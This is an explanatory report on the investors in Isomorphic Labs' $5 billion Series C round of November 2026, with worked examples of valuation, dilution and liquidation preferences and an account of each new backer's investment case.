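# The investors in Isomorphic Labs' $5 billion Series C of November 2026

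## Isomorphic Labs, its three funding rounds and the November 2026 backers

Isomorphic Labs is a London company that uses artificial intelligence to design medicines. Demis Hassabis, who also runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, founded it in 2021 inside Alphabet, Google's parent company. On 17 November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a $5 billion Series C funding round led by two American investment firms, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital. It was the company's third announced round in under twenty months and took the total to $7.7 billion.

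That is a lot of money for a company whose results so far are all preclinical, meaning they come from the laboratory or from animals and not yet from people. Isomorphic named ten backers but didn't disclose the price or their stakes, so any account of the round has to distinguish between what the company has stated, what reporters have heard from people close to the talks, and what one can calculate from the two.

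### From AlphaFold to a drug design engine

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body and changing what it does, so knowing the protein's shape is a great help to chemists. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure, and finding that structure by experiment can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 showed that a computer could predict it from the amino acid sequence alone. Hassabis built Isomorphic Labs on that result. In the founding announcement (Isomorphic Labs, 2021), he described biology as an information processing system and suggested that it might share an underlying structure with information science. The company takes its name from this "isomorphic mapping". Kahn (2021), in *DeepMind spins out new Alphabet company focused on drug discovery*, reported that Hassabis would lead the new business "in its initial phase".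 Five years later he is still chief executive, with Max Jaderberg as president.

The company was small when outside investors first invested. Endole's *Isomorphic Labs Limited*, a page of UK company-register data, lists 125 staff for 2024, up from 71 the year before. By then the company was known for AlphaFold 3, which it released with Google DeepMind in May 2024. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up most pills. Later that year Hassabis and his DeepMind colleague John Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction.

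A structure is still a long way from a drug. A chemist also needs to know where on the protein a molecule could sit and how tightly it would hold on. The company's answer is IsoDDE, short for Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, a proprietary set of AI models that tackle these problems together. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) published results for some of them:

- **Structure.** One public benchmark tests models on pairs of proteins and small molecules unlike anything in their training data. On the hardest cases IsoDDE found the right position roughly half the time and AlphaFold 3 about a quarter of the time, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026), which adds that the gap narrowed on more familiar structures.
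- **Binding strength.** IsoDDE beat other deep-learning methods on three public benchmarks. It could also beat the slower physics-based simulations that chemists treat as the standard, and it did so without the experimental crystal structures that those simulations need.
- **Binding sites.** From nothing but the amino acid sequence of cereblon, a protein that helps cells to dispose of damaged proteins, IsoDDE located both the site that drug designers had used for fifteen years and a hidden second one that experimenters had only just found.

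These are the company's own measurements, and outsiders cannot run IsoDDE to check them. Clinical Laboratory International notes that the technical report discloses little about how the models work or how the company trained them, which drew criticism from developers of open-source alternatives. Other scientists were impressed, according to a *Nature* article quoted in Human Progress' *Scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off's exclusive new AI*. Investors also have reason to be cautious because a molecule can bind its target well and still be toxic or do nothing for the patient.

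Isomorphic applies IsoDDE to its own drug programmes, mainly in oncology and immunology, and to programmes shared with pharmaceutical companies. Isomorphic Labs' *Ambitious challenges demand pioneering collaborations* lists four partners. Novartis and Eli Lilly were the first, in January 2024 (Barton, 2024, *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs to collaborate with Novartis, Lilly on AI-driven drug discovery*). The Novartis collaboration began with three difficult targets, and a year later Isomorphic Labs (2025) announced up to three more programmes on the same financial terms. Johnson & Johnson signed in January 2026. Merck (MSD outside the United States and Canada) followed on 19 November, two days after the Series C.

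The two most recent deals divide the work in much the same way. In the Johnson & Johnson deal, Isomorphic does the prediction and design on computers, while Johnson & Johnson runs the experiments and takes the programmes forward (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). The Merck agreement covers small molecules against a single cancer target. Merck supplies data for IsoDDE to run on and handles everything from preclinical development to manufacturing and sales (Morningstar, *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration*, 2026). Isomorphic gets an upfront payment of undisclosed size, further payments if the project passes agreed milestones, and royalties on sales. It can also share the development costs in return for higher royalties.

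pharmaphorum's *J&J bets on Isomorphic for AI-powered drug hunt* puts the Lilly and Novartis pledges at almost $3 billion together. Lilly agreed to pay only $45 million of that upfront and Novartis $37.5 million, and most of the rest depends on research that may fail. The two upfront sums come to $82.5 million, about 1% of what Isomorphic has raised from investors. The partnerships are decent evidence that experienced drug companies think the technology is worth trying, but they could not have paid for the company's plans.

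### Three rounds in under twenty months

Alphabet was Isomorphic Labs' only announced investor until March 2025, when the company announced what it called its first external funding round (Isomorphic Labs, 2025). The company did not label that round a Series A, although it called the next one, in May 2026, a Series B (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

| Date announced | Size | Lead | Returning investors | New investors |
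|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | $600 million | Thrive Capital | Alphabet | Thrive Capital, GV |
| 12 May 2026 (Series B) | $2.1 billion | Thrive Capital | Thrive Capital, Alphabet, GV | MGX, Temasek, CapitalG, UK Sovereign AI Fund |
| 17 November 2026 (Series C) | $5 billion | Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital | Alphabet, Thrive Capital, GV, MGX, Temasek, CapitalG, UK Sovereign AI Fund | Greenoaks, Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, "several other new investors" |

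The second round came more than thirteen months after the first, and the third came six months after the second. The Series C makes up 65% of the $7.7 billion raised in the three rounds, a total that excludes any money Alphabet put in before 2025. The UK register shows an issue of new shares in September 2024, almost seven months before the first external round.

The word "external" can also mislead, because GV and CapitalG are Alphabet's own investment arms. Here, "outside money" means money from anyone other than Alphabet, GV and CapitalG. Of the three named participants in the March 2025 round, only Thrive contributed outside money. Isomorphic has not published how much of any of the three rounds was outside money.

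### The full list of backers

These are the Series C investors as the company's news release gives them, grouped here by kind:

- Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, the co-leads, both new to the company
- Andreessen Horowitz, a Californian venture firm also known as a16z, and "several other new investors" without names
- Alphabet itself, investing directly
- GV and CapitalG, Alphabet's investment arms
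- Thrive Capital, the New York firm that led the two earlier rounds
- MGX of Abu Dhabi, Temasek of Singapore and the UK Sovereign AI Fund, all three state-backed

Short accounts tend to omit the bottom half of this list. MoveTheNeedle.news names the co-leads, Sequoia and Greenoaks, along with Andreessen Horowitz and Alphabet, but leaves out Thrive and all three state-backed funds. *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks* (Dina, 2026) names only the co-leads in its headline, though the article lists every investor. The buyers included the company's parent, two of the parent's investment arms and vehicles of three governments, so a shortened list can wrongly suggest that a few American venture firms put up the whole $5 billion. Nobody outside the deal knows how much of the money came from the venture firms.

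Alphabet is also the only backer whose contribution the company described, calling it "continued significant investment" without giving a figure. The company says the round was oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more than it accepted, but it did not say by how much. Because a company chooses the size of its own round, this shows little except that the money was not hard to raise.

### How a venture round works

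In a venture round, a private company sells new shares to raise cash for the business. The investors who buy in the same round form a syndicate. Negotiating with each of them separately would be slow, so one of them, the lead investor, negotiates the price and terms that the others accept. The lead usually also does the most thorough due diligence, the review of a company's legal and financial position before an investor commits. Greenoaks and Sequoia co-led the November round. Lead investors often invest the most, but they don't have to, so we can't tell how much either firm paid from its role alone.

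Much of the money a venture firm invests belongs to other people. *What is Venture Capital?*, from the American industry's trade association, NVCA, describes the usual arrangement, in which the firm sets up each fund as a partnership and manages it as the general partner. The limited partners, such as pension funds, insurers, endowments and foundations, promise money, and the firm draws it from them as it makes investments. The partnership is set up to last ten years but often lasts longer, and the payoff comes when a bigger company buys the start-up or the start-up lists on a stock exchange. A fund that backs a company typically reserves three or four times its first investment for later rounds, so it is fairly ordinary for an early backer like Thrive to invest again. The model fits Alphabet and the state-backed funds less well, because Alphabet invests corporate money and the state-backed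 funds answer to governments.

A private company has no stock market price, so it negotiates its valuation with investors, as Holloway's *Pre-Money and Post-Money Valuation* explains. The pre-money valuation is the value they agree on before the new cash arrives. Silicon Legal's *Equity Financing Reference Sheet* (2025) defines the post-money valuation as the pre-money valuation plus the new funds.

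Perkins Coie, a law firm, gives an example of a company with 6 million shares, of which 4 million belong to the founders and 2 million are for staff options. Investors agree to pay $0.50 a share, which makes the pre-money valuation $3 million. The company then creates 4 million new shares and sells them for $2 million. It now has 10 million shares and a post-money valuation of $5 million, and the new investors own 40% of it. The founders still have their 4 million shares, but their stake has dropped from 67% to 40%, which is called dilution. At $0.50 a share, their holding is worth $2 million both before and after the sale, but their share of the votes usually falls with their stake.

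Two formulas cover the general case:

- new investors' percentage = new cash ÷ post-money valuation
- an existing owner's percentage afterwards = percentage before × pre-money valuation ÷ post-money valuation

The second one holds only for an owner who buys nothing in the round. If the founders had bought 1 million of the new shares, they would own 5 million out of 10 million, or half the company. Alphabet buys some of the new shares in each Isomorphic round, so its percentage falls more slowly than the size of the rounds would suggest.

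Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary shares lack. According to the glossary of the SEC, the American securities regulator (2024), holders of ordinary ("common") stock are paid last in a sale, after lenders and preferred shareholders. Suppose a buyer later takes over the company in the example for only $2.5 million, and the preferred shareholders have the right to get their purchase price back first. The new investors collect their full $2 million, and the founders and staff share the remaining $500,000. If the money were split by ownership percentage, the new investors would get $1 million.

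This is why start-up valuations deserve some suspicion. The headline figure is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares, as if the older ones carried the same protection. Investors with strong repayment rights can also accept a higher price, because those rights reduce their losses if the price proves too high. Isomorphic has not said what class of shares it sold in November, or what rights came with them.

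### What the money is for

The company says it will use the Series C to develop IsoDDE further and extend it to new areas of biology. It plans to build a network of partners to study the mechanisms of disease, and what it calls global infrastructure for "AI-led bioengineering". It will also fund the resources needed for translational and clinical development, the work of taking a candidate drug from the laboratory into human trials.

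According to Dina, Hassabis told Bloomberg that the company wants a platform that can produce "hundreds of drugs a year" and that more than twenty programmes are under way. He also wants to move from small molecules into nearly every other kind of drug, including large biological molecules.

Some of these uses also appeared in the earlier rounds. The March 2025 money was for AI research, hiring and getting the company's own drugs into clinical development. The May 2026 money was for IsoDDE, hiring and moving drugs towards the clinic. The November announcement is the first of the three to mention infrastructure for clinical development. Trials are usually the most expensive part of making a drug, so a much larger round makes some sense, though how much is hard to judge from outside. The company hasn't said how much it will spend on each of the four uses, and its statements are consistent with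 most of the $5 billion going on computing or on trials.

### What the company has not disclosed

EconoTimes' *Isomorphic Labs Raises $5 Billion to Advance AI Drug Programs* (2026) is unusually explicit about the gaps in the announcement. With a few additions from the news release itself, the undisclosed items are:

- the valuation, whether pre-money or post-money (the figure of about $50 billion comes from Bloomberg, which cited people familiar with the talks on 4 November)
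- the size of each investor's cheque, Alphabet's included
- the percentage of the company that any investor now owns
- the terms of the shares, such as repayment rights, voting rights and seats on the board
- the names of the "several other new investors"
- the identity of the drug candidates, the detailed preclinical data and the date of the first trial

Later filings may supply a little of the missing information. UK companies must report new share issues, and Isomorphic Labs Limited reported one dated 31 March 2025, the day it announced its first external round. These filings give the number of new shares but not the names of the buyers.

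## What $5 billion buys at a valuation of about $50 billion

At a valuation of $50 billion, $5 billion buys about a tenth of the company. Alphabet and the other Series C investors share that tenth, so no newcomer can have become a large owner through this round alone. The $50 billion is a reported figure, though, and all the reporting goes back to Bloomberg.

### Where the $50 billion figure comes from

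Bloomberg first reported the talks on 8 October 2026, five months after the Series B. Its unnamed sources gave a valuation of at least $40 billion and possibly as much as $50 billion. Gonzalez (2026), in *Alphabet’s biolab in funding talks at $40B valuation*, used the lower figure, while Deutscher (2026), in *Alphabet spinoff Isomorphic Labs reportedly raising funding at up to $50B valuation*, used the higher one. Both articles appeared that same day and rely on Bloomberg's report, so they don't corroborate each other. The talks were still at an early stage, and Deutscher says Bloomberg did not report the size of the round or name the investors.

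By 4 November, Bloomberg had narrowed the valuation to about $50 billion and put the size of the round at about $5 billion. Its sources said the financing had not closed and the details could change (Dina, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round*). The company declined to disclose a valuation when it announced the round, according to a Reuters report that MoveTheNeedle.news cites.

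Bloomberg reported the $50 billion valuation while the deal was still under negotiation, and investors can change a price before they sign. Some later coverage treats the figure as settled. *AI制药史上最大融资来了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, credits Bloomberg but gives $50 billion as the valuation the company has reached.

The reported valuation is still probably close to the final price. Bloomberg's sources gave the correct size of the round two weeks early, which is some reason to trust them on the valuation too. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026) notes that Bloomberg had also reported the plans for the May round before the company announced it.

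There seems to be no public valuation, official or leaked, for either earlier round. 董's *估值至少达400亿美元！Alphabet旗下AI 药物研发公司Isomorphic Labs正就融资进行谈判*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, says Hassabis declined to give one in May 2026. *Isomorphic Labs IPO*, a page on Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, listed no share price or post-money valuation in July 2025, almost four months after the first external round.

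董 nevertheless describes the October target as a big jump from the previous round. That may well be true, but the size of the jump depends on what fraction of the company the May investors bought for their $2.1 billion. If they bought 20%, the post-money valuation in May was $10.5 billion. A pre-money valuation of $45 billion in November would then mean that the price of a share had more than quadrupled in six months. If they bought only 5%, the May valuation was already $42 billion and the share price has risen by about 7%. (Both calculations assume that the company issued no other shares in between.)

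### How much of the company the round bought

The reports do not specify whether the $50 billion valuation is pre-money or post-money. If it is post-money, the buyers own 5 ÷ 50, or 10%. If it is pre-money, the company is worth $55 billion once the cash arrives, and they own 5 ÷ 55, or 9.1%. The table also shows the bottom of Bloomberg's October range, in case the valuation fell before the deal closed. The $1 billion cheque is hypothetical.

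| Valuation | Stake for the whole $5 billion | Stake for a $1 billion cheque |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion post-money | 10% | 2% |
| $50 billion pre-money | 9.1% | 1.8% |
| $40 billion post-money | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| $40 billion pre-money | 11.1% | 2.2% |

The uncertainty makes little difference overall. In all four cases, the buyers together own between about 9% and 12.5% of the company, and someone who invested $1 billion owns around 2%.

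Most of the individual stakes must be smaller than that. Isomorphic Labs named ten investors in the round and mentioned several more. If the ten had supplied all the money equally, each would have paid $500 million and received 1% at $50 billion post-money. The unnamed investors bring that average down. The co-leads, Greenoaks and Sequoia, may have bought much more than the average, but even if each had supplied a quarter of the round, each would own only 2.5%.

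Alphabet's purchase left fewer shares for the other investors in the round. If Alphabet supplied $2 billion, for example, the others got 6% of the company between them. Alphabet's total stake has to be calculated separately, since most of its shares predate the round.

The same goes for Thrive and the other returning investors, whose stakes include whatever they bought earlier. An investor who owned 5% before the Series C and bought nothing in it now owns 4.5%, again at $50 billion post-money. To stay at 5%, that investor had to buy 5% of the new shares, for $250 million. All the earlier investors took part, but they may not all have kept their percentages.

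### What return the price requires

For an investor to triple its money, which is not an unusual goal for a venture firm, Isomorphic would have to become worth $150 billion, assuming it never issues another share. Only the largest drug companies are worth that much. At an illustrative valuation of 15 times annual profit, the company would need to earn $10 billion a year.

However, Isomorphic will probably issue more shares to pay for its clinical trials. If later rounds dilute the Series C buyers by 20%, a 2% stake bought for $1 billion shrinks to 1.6%. For that stake to be worth $3 billion, the company has to be worth $187.5 billion. Part of that value would be cash from the later investors, but the drugs and the technology would have to account for most of it.

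Because the company may fail, an investor who wants to triple its money on average needs the shares to more than triple in value if the company succeeds. If there is a one-in-two chance that the shares become worthless, success has to return six times the money, which requires a company worth $300 billion, ignoring any further dilution. At the same odds, the company would have to be worth $100 billion for the investor to break even on average.

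Tripling in five years is a return of about 25% a year, while tripling in ten years, the usual planned life of a venture fund, is less than 12% a year. Isomorphic is early-stage for a company at this price. Two days before Bloomberg's November report, Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, described the company as being in its "first innings", with its drug work still preclinical, according to Dina. In January Hassabis expected the first clinical trials by the end of 2026, but when the round closed he would not give Bloomberg an updated target, Dina reported.

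The investors may not have to wait for an approved drug to make a return. If Isomorphic lists on a stock exchange after some good trial results, they can sell their shares to people who expect the drugs to succeed. Their return then depends on the share price, which may reflect investors' enthusiasm for AI more than the number of patients who have taken the drugs.

Recursion Pharmaceuticals is a useful comparison because it also uses AI to discover drugs and its shares trade publicly. It already has drug candidates in clinical trials. 虎嗅网 puts its market value at about $1.9 billion, so at $50 billion Isomorphic is worth more than 25 times as much. The $5 billion from the Series C could buy Recursion twice at its market value. Investors in Isomorphic evidently think that its technology is far better, or that it can produce many more drugs. The comparison isn't enough to tell whether $50 billion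 is too much, but it shows that having drugs in clinical trials can account for only a small part of the price.

### The rights that usually come with the shares

A holder of 2% has very little power in a shareholder vote. Late-stage investors therefore negotiate for protection that doesn't depend on the size of their stake, and they usually get it through preferred shares and an agreement with the company. The details vary from deal to deal, but these are the common ones:

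- Repayment preference. This is the right to be repaid first in a sale, and it usually covers a winding-up too. With the simplest version, known as a "1× non-participating" preference, the investor chooses between taking its money back and converting its shares into ordinary ones to take its percentage of the price.
- The right to invest again. The investor can buy enough shares in the next round to keep its percentage. This is a right and not a duty, so it's most valuable when the company is doing well and other people want the shares.
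- Information rights. The company sends the investor regular accounts and budgets, which matter more in a private company because it publishes so little.
- A board seat, or permission to attend board meetings without a vote. Big investors and leads are the likeliest to get one.
- Vetoes. The company needs the preferred shareholders' consent for certain decisions, such as selling itself or creating new shares that rank ahead of theirs.
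- Protection against a lower price. If the company later sells shares for less than the investor paid, the investor's preferred shares convert into a larger number of ordinary ones.

Any of these could be in the Series C terms. The repayment preference is the easiest to put numbers on. Assume that the Series C buyers own 10%, that they have a 1× non-participating preference, and that nobody else has one. This is how a sale of Isomorphic would divide the money:

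| Sale price | 10% of the price | What the Series C buyers take | What everyone else takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $90 billion |
| $25 billion | $2.5 billion | $5 billion | $20 billion |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| $4 billion | $0.4 billion | $4 billion | nothing |

The liquidation preference matters only if the company sells for less than $50 billion, because above that price the Series C buyers do better by converting to ordinary shares. Below it, the preference protects the buyers at the ordinary shareholders' expense. In a sale at $25 billion, half the valuation, the buyers would still get back their full $5 billion.

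### Why the headline figure can overstate the company's value

A headline valuation prices the older shares as if they had the same repayment preference as the newest ones. This overstates their value by an amount that depends on how likely a bad outcome is.

Suppose Isomorphic has an even chance of selling for $80 billion or $2 billion, and ignore the time investors have to wait. The Series C buyers would get $8 billion in the good case and the full $2 billion in the bad one. That averages $5 billion, which is what they paid, so a post-money valuation of $50 billion is fair to them. But the average sale price is only $41 billion. At the $50 billion valuation, the older shares are worth $45 billion. Their owners would get either $72 billion or nothing, an average of $36 billion, so the valuation overstates the value of those shares by 25%.

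Without the preference, the same 10% would be worth $4.1 billion to the buyers. The other $900 million buys the right to be paid first.

These odds are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the chance of the $2 billion sale is reduced to one in ten, the good outcome has to be only about $53 billion for the buyers to break even. The older shares are then worth $43.2 billion on average, so the headline valuation overstates their value by about 4%. The overstatement is largest for companies that could either succeed enormously or fail almost completely, such as a drug company that has not yet begun human trials.

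Other terms can widen the gap. With a 2× preference, the buyers could claim the first $10 billion from a sale, and they would double their money at any price between $10 billion and $100 billion. The investors in the two earlier rounds may also have repayment rights. If all $7.7 billion raised since March 2025 carries a 1× preference, ordinary shareholders receive nothing from a sale below that amount unless some preferred shareholders convert.

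However, preferred shares normally convert into ordinary ones when a company lists on a stock exchange, and the repayment preference then disappears. An investor who expects Isomorphic to list at a high price has little reason to pay much for that preference. It matters most to staff, because start-ups usually pay employees in ordinary shares or in options to buy them. An employee who multiplies a percentage stake by $50 billion may overestimate its value.

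### The UK filings and the missing share terms

A UK company's articles of association usually set out these terms, including what each class of share entitles its owner to. If the company changes its articles, it has to file the new version at Companies House, the public register. The forms it files there for new share issues give the class of the shares, the amount paid for each one and the total number of shares in existence. Multiplying the price per share by that total gives the post-money valuation.

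This makes the secrecy around Isomorphic's earlier valuations a little surprising. Besides the share issue of 31 March 2025, Endole lists one by Isomorphic Labs Limited on 31 August that doesn't match any announced round. It could be either a later instalment of the $600 million or additional money from Alphabet. If the outside investors bought their shares in Isomorphic Labs Limited, the price could be worked out from the form for the March issue alone.

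There are signs that Thrive and GV bought their preferred shares in another entity. The documents Endole shows for October 2023 to September 2025 include the share issues but no new articles, which the company would be expected to file if it had created preferred shares for them. Endole also lists only one shareholder, although that count may date from before the first external round.

The company's choice of directors is further evidence of this. Companies House's *Company Overview for ISOMORPHIC LABS LIMITED (13223825)* lists two, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan, both directors since the company was incorporated in February 2021. Yi's correspondence address is Google's headquarters in California, and Bohan's is a Google office in Dublin. Endole still listed the same two directors in late 2025, months after Thrive invested, so neither Thrive nor Hassabis had a seat on that board.

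A plausible explanation is that Isomorphic Labs Limited is a subsidiary and the investors own shares in a holding company above it. This common arrangement would explain the single shareholder, the unchanged board and the lack of new articles. Alternatively, the investors could have bought an existing class of shares in the UK company, with their extra rights set out in a private agreement that doesn't have to appear on the register.

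If there is a holding company, how much it must disclose publicly depends on where it is registered. American companies set out their share classes in a certificate of incorporation, which Forge uses to estimate post-money valuations. Some other countries require much less disclosure. Checking the $50 billion valuation, or finding out which investors get paid first, would require first identifying the company that sold the shares.

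## The new investors: Greenoaks, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz

Greenoaks, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the three American firms that joined in November, are best known for backing software and internet companies, though Andreessen Horowitz also runs separate funds for biology and health. In the company's news release, the two co-leads each explain in three or four sentences why they invested, while Andreessen Horowitz is only named.

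The three new investors bought in while others were getting pickier. In May 2026 BioSpace reported that biotech funding had been moving towards later-stage drugs for at least a year, because investors wanted less risk. Just after the Series C, investors told Eluri (2026), in *Milestone Monday*, that an AI label was no longer enough to get funding and that money was going to companies with drugs already in trials. Isomorphic has no drug in trials, yet it raised far more than the $3 billion that Altos Labs took in 2022, which was still the biggest biotech round as of May 2026. Zercher, whom BioSpace interviewed, said that rounds like Isomorphic's "give tech capital a place to go in biotech", and that description fits all three newcomers.

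### Greenoaks and the search for molecules

Neil Mehta founded Greenoaks, a San Francisco firm, in 2012. It invests large sums in a few companies and often buys more of the ones that do well. Its best-known success is Coupang, the South Korean online retailer that listed in New York in 2021. More recently, Greenoaks, Sequoia and two other firms led a $65 billion round for the AI company Anthropic, according to FeedBagel's *Demis Hassabis raises $2.1 billion for Isomorphic Labs*.

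Each investment matters more in a concentrated fund. If a fund put a tenth of its money in Isomorphic and lost that tenth, its other investments would have to gain 11% for the fund to break even. Greenoaks built its reputation on retail and software investments, so its record is weak evidence of how well it can judge a drug company.

Mehta argues that finding and developing medicines is "an optimization challenge of almost infinite scale", and that Isomorphic's deep learning systems can search the possibilities systematically. Optimizing here means looking through possible molecules for the one that scores best on binding its target, leaving other proteins alone, reaching the right part of the body and not poisoning the patient.

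"Almost infinite" is a fair description of the number of possible drug-like molecules. Sequoia Capital's *The Quest to ‘Solve All Diseases’ with AI*, an April 2025 interview with Isomorphic's Max Jaderberg, gives the number as at least 10^40 in its summary and as 10^60 in the interviewer's introduction. Either is too many to check one by one, since a computer that checked a billion molecules a second would need about 3 × 10^23 years to get through the smaller number.

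Nobody can test them all, so the search has to be selective. In outline it works like this:

1. A generative model proposes molecules.
2. Other models predict how each one would behave, which gives it a score.
3. An AI agent uses the scores to decide where to look next, much as DeepMind's AlphaGo learned which moves in the game of Go were worth considering.
4. Chemists make the most promising molecules and test them, and the results help to improve the models.

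The weak point of the search is how it scores answers. Jaderberg explained in the interview that reinforcement learning, the method he worked on at DeepMind, needs only a way to tell whether an answer was good, not the right answer in advance. In Go, the rules determine who won at the end of every game, but in medicine the real results come from patients after years of trials, so the search has to rely on predictions of them.

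A large search also tends to pick out molecules whose predicted scores are too high. If the prediction errors are as large as the real differences between molecules, and both follow a bell curve, then half of the top-ranked molecule's apparent advantage over the average one is, on average, error. Searching more molecules will find better ones but won't change that fraction, whereas more accurate models and laboratory tests will reduce it.

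Mehta's claim covers developing medicines as well as discovering them, and I think the second half is harder to defend on this argument.

The case for optimization is strongest where a computer can score many options cheaply, unlike in clinical trials, which are slow and expensive. Fortune (2026) reported that Fiona Marshall, who runs biomedical research at Novartis, an Isomorphic partner, suggested AI could eventually take five years off the average discovery timeline, but that nothing can replace safety trials in people. If Marshall is right, better search will bring more and better molecules to trials, but the trials will take about as long as before.

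### Sequoia and the general drug design engine

Sequoia was founded in 1972 and invested early in Apple, Nvidia and Google. It invests at every stage, from a company's first months to rounds of several billion dollars. It was also the first investor in Atari, which its partner Stephanie Zhan mentioned in the interview after Jaderberg described training DeepMind's early systems on Atari games.

Konstantine Buhler, the Sequoia partner quoted in the news release, said that Isomorphic is building "foundational technology for the future of medicine" and turning AI into a growing portfolio of drug candidates.

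The 2025 interview took place nineteen months before the deal, but it is a good guide to what "foundational" could mean here. Jaderberg contrasted Isomorphic's approach with what he called local models. A team using a local model collects data on one target or one family of molecules, fits a small neural network to it, and uses the predictions to plan the next batch of molecules. The team has to start again for the next target, whereas AlphaFold 3 works on any protein and any small molecule without further training. If every important model were that general, Isomorphic could spread the cost of building them over hundreds of drug programmes.

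Jaderberg said the company needed "half a dozen AlphaFolds", meaning breakthroughs in predicting other basic features of biology and chemistry about as accurately as experiments can measure them. He said it had already made significant advances in areas besides structure.

A simple example shows why one or two wouldn't be enough. If a drug has to pass six independent tests and a typical candidate has a 50% chance on each, only 1.6% of candidates pass all six. With an 80% chance on each test, 26% pass. But if candidates are certain to pass five of the tests and have only a 10% chance on the sixth, such as toxicity, nine in ten still fail. The results that Isomorphic published in February 2026 were about how molecules fit and bind, so they don't show whether it has solved the rest.

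Buhler's second claim is harder to check from outside. The twenty-odd programmes and the deals with Johnson & Johnson and Merck are consistent with a growing portfolio, but a programme can be years away from having a molecule ready to test in people. Isomorphic had not disclosed any molecules from its pipeline by May, according to BioSpace, and the November announcement named none. Sequoia may well have seen confidential data before it invested.

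The schedule has also slipped. Hassabis first gave the end of 2025 as the target for first trials, then the end of 2026. According to Quartz (2026), he said he "misspoke" the first time and had meant preclinical work. Dina reports that he said in November that the company's regulatory submissions were on track and that it would have more to announce in 2027. Dina adds that no regulator has yet approved an AI-designed drug.

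Sequoia has more experience investing in health than Greenoaks, with mixed results. In 2017 it led a $250 million round for 23andMe, which sold genetic tests and hoped to use its customers' data to find new drugs. That plan resembles Buhler's case in that the value was supposed to come from a general resource that could produce many medicines. 23andMe closed its drug programme in November 2024 and filed for bankruptcy four months later. Sequoia did better with Guardant Health, which makes blood tests for cancer, but those tests don't have to go through drug trials.

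Sequoia's most similar earlier investment was in Xaira Therapeutics, which launched in 2024 with more than $1 billion to design drugs with AI. Sequoia was one of several investors. It is too early to tell whether it chose well.

### Andreessen Horowitz

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded their firm in 2009. It gave no reasons for this investment in the news release and doesn't seem to have published any since, but it has written about AI and biology for years.

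Its central idea is that biology is becoming a branch of engineering. a16z's *Bio Fund II*, which introduced a $450 million fund, argued that biology would be part of every industry, from food and textiles to energy, because they all depend on arranging atoms and molecules. The fund could invest at any stage, and its interests included machine learning for diagnosis and treatment. According to the firm's profile on Health Evolution, its health team has backed companies using AI and other technologies for more than a decade.

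In a more recent post explaining its investment in Biomni Lab, an AI workspace for biologists, a16z made a different argument. It wrote that the system improves as scientists use it, because their research provides direct feedback. By that reasoning, the most-used product improves faster than its rivals. Isomorphic could benefit similarly if its partners' experiments improve IsoDDE, but that depends on what the partners let it keep and learn from. a16z gave these reasons for other investments and may have had different ones for investing in Isomorphic.

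Nor has the firm said which of its funds bought the shares. There are at least three possibilities:

- **The growth fund.** In January 2026 Andreessen Horowitz announced more than $15 billion in new funds, of which $6.75 billion was for growth-stage companies.
- **The biology and health fund.** The same announcement included $700 million for this area. A $500 million cheque would have used up 71% of it, and venture funds normally limit how much they put into one company.
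- **The fund with Eli Lilly.** a16z's *Announcement* (2025) describes a fund of up to $500 million for companies at all stages, including those with "therapeutic platforms". Lilly is also one of Isomorphic's partners, so an investment from this fund would give it an indirect financial interest in a company that it pays for research.

If the cheque was large, it most likely came from the growth fund, but a $50 million cheque could have come from any of the funds.

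The firm was an early backer of EQRx, which planned to sell new cancer drugs at much lower prices than its competitors. EQRx had drugs with clinical data, but American regulators wanted further trials, which made much of the plan unworkable. Revolution Medicines bought the company in 2023, largely for its cash. EQRx's business didn't depend on AI, but Isomorphic's drugs will face the same regulators.

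In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz led a $372 million round for Formation Bio, which acquires drugs that other companies have discovered and uses AI to run their development more efficiently. Sequoia and Thrive Capital also invested, so three of Isomorphic's backers have put money into the development stage, which better molecule design doesn't speed up. The successes listed on Andreessen Horowitz's website are a poor guide to its overall record, since the firm warns that the investments shown there are not representative.

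### One drug, a licensing business or a platform

Both co-leads discuss the technology in their statements, but neither explains how it would earn enough to justify a valuation of about $50 billion. It could do so in three broad ways.

*Reimagining Drug Discovery with AI* is a pitch to Isomorphic from Stripes, a New York investment firm that isn't among the named investors. Stripes is trying to persuade Isomorphic to take its money, so it has good reason to flatter the company. The pitch is also careless in places. For example, it gives the accuracy of protein structure prediction before AlphaFold 2 as 40% on one page and 57% on another. But it is useful because it puts prices on things that the co-leads leave vague.

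Stripes values a very good drug in Phase 3, the last large stage of trials before approval, at about $3.4 billion. The largest acquisition it lists, Gilead's purchase of the cell therapy company Kite for $11.9 billion, was for less than a quarter of $50 billion. A single drug can be worth more, and Merck's cancer medicine Keytruda brings in about $30 billion a year, but an investor who paid this price in the hope of one such drug would be making a bet that was very unlikely to pay off.

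Isomorphic could become a licensing business, leaving the trials to its partners and earning its money from milestone payments and royalties. At the illustrative 15 times annual profit used earlier, a $50 billion company needs to earn about $3.3 billion a year. If Isomorphic received a 10% royalty and had no costs, its partners would have to sell $33 billion worth of its drugs every year. Selling access to the software looks even less promising. Stripes describes a subscription of a little over $100,000 for the cosmetics company Estée Lauder, which is not on Isomorphic's own list of partners. At $100,000 each, Isomorphic would need about 33,000 customers to bring in $3.3 billion.

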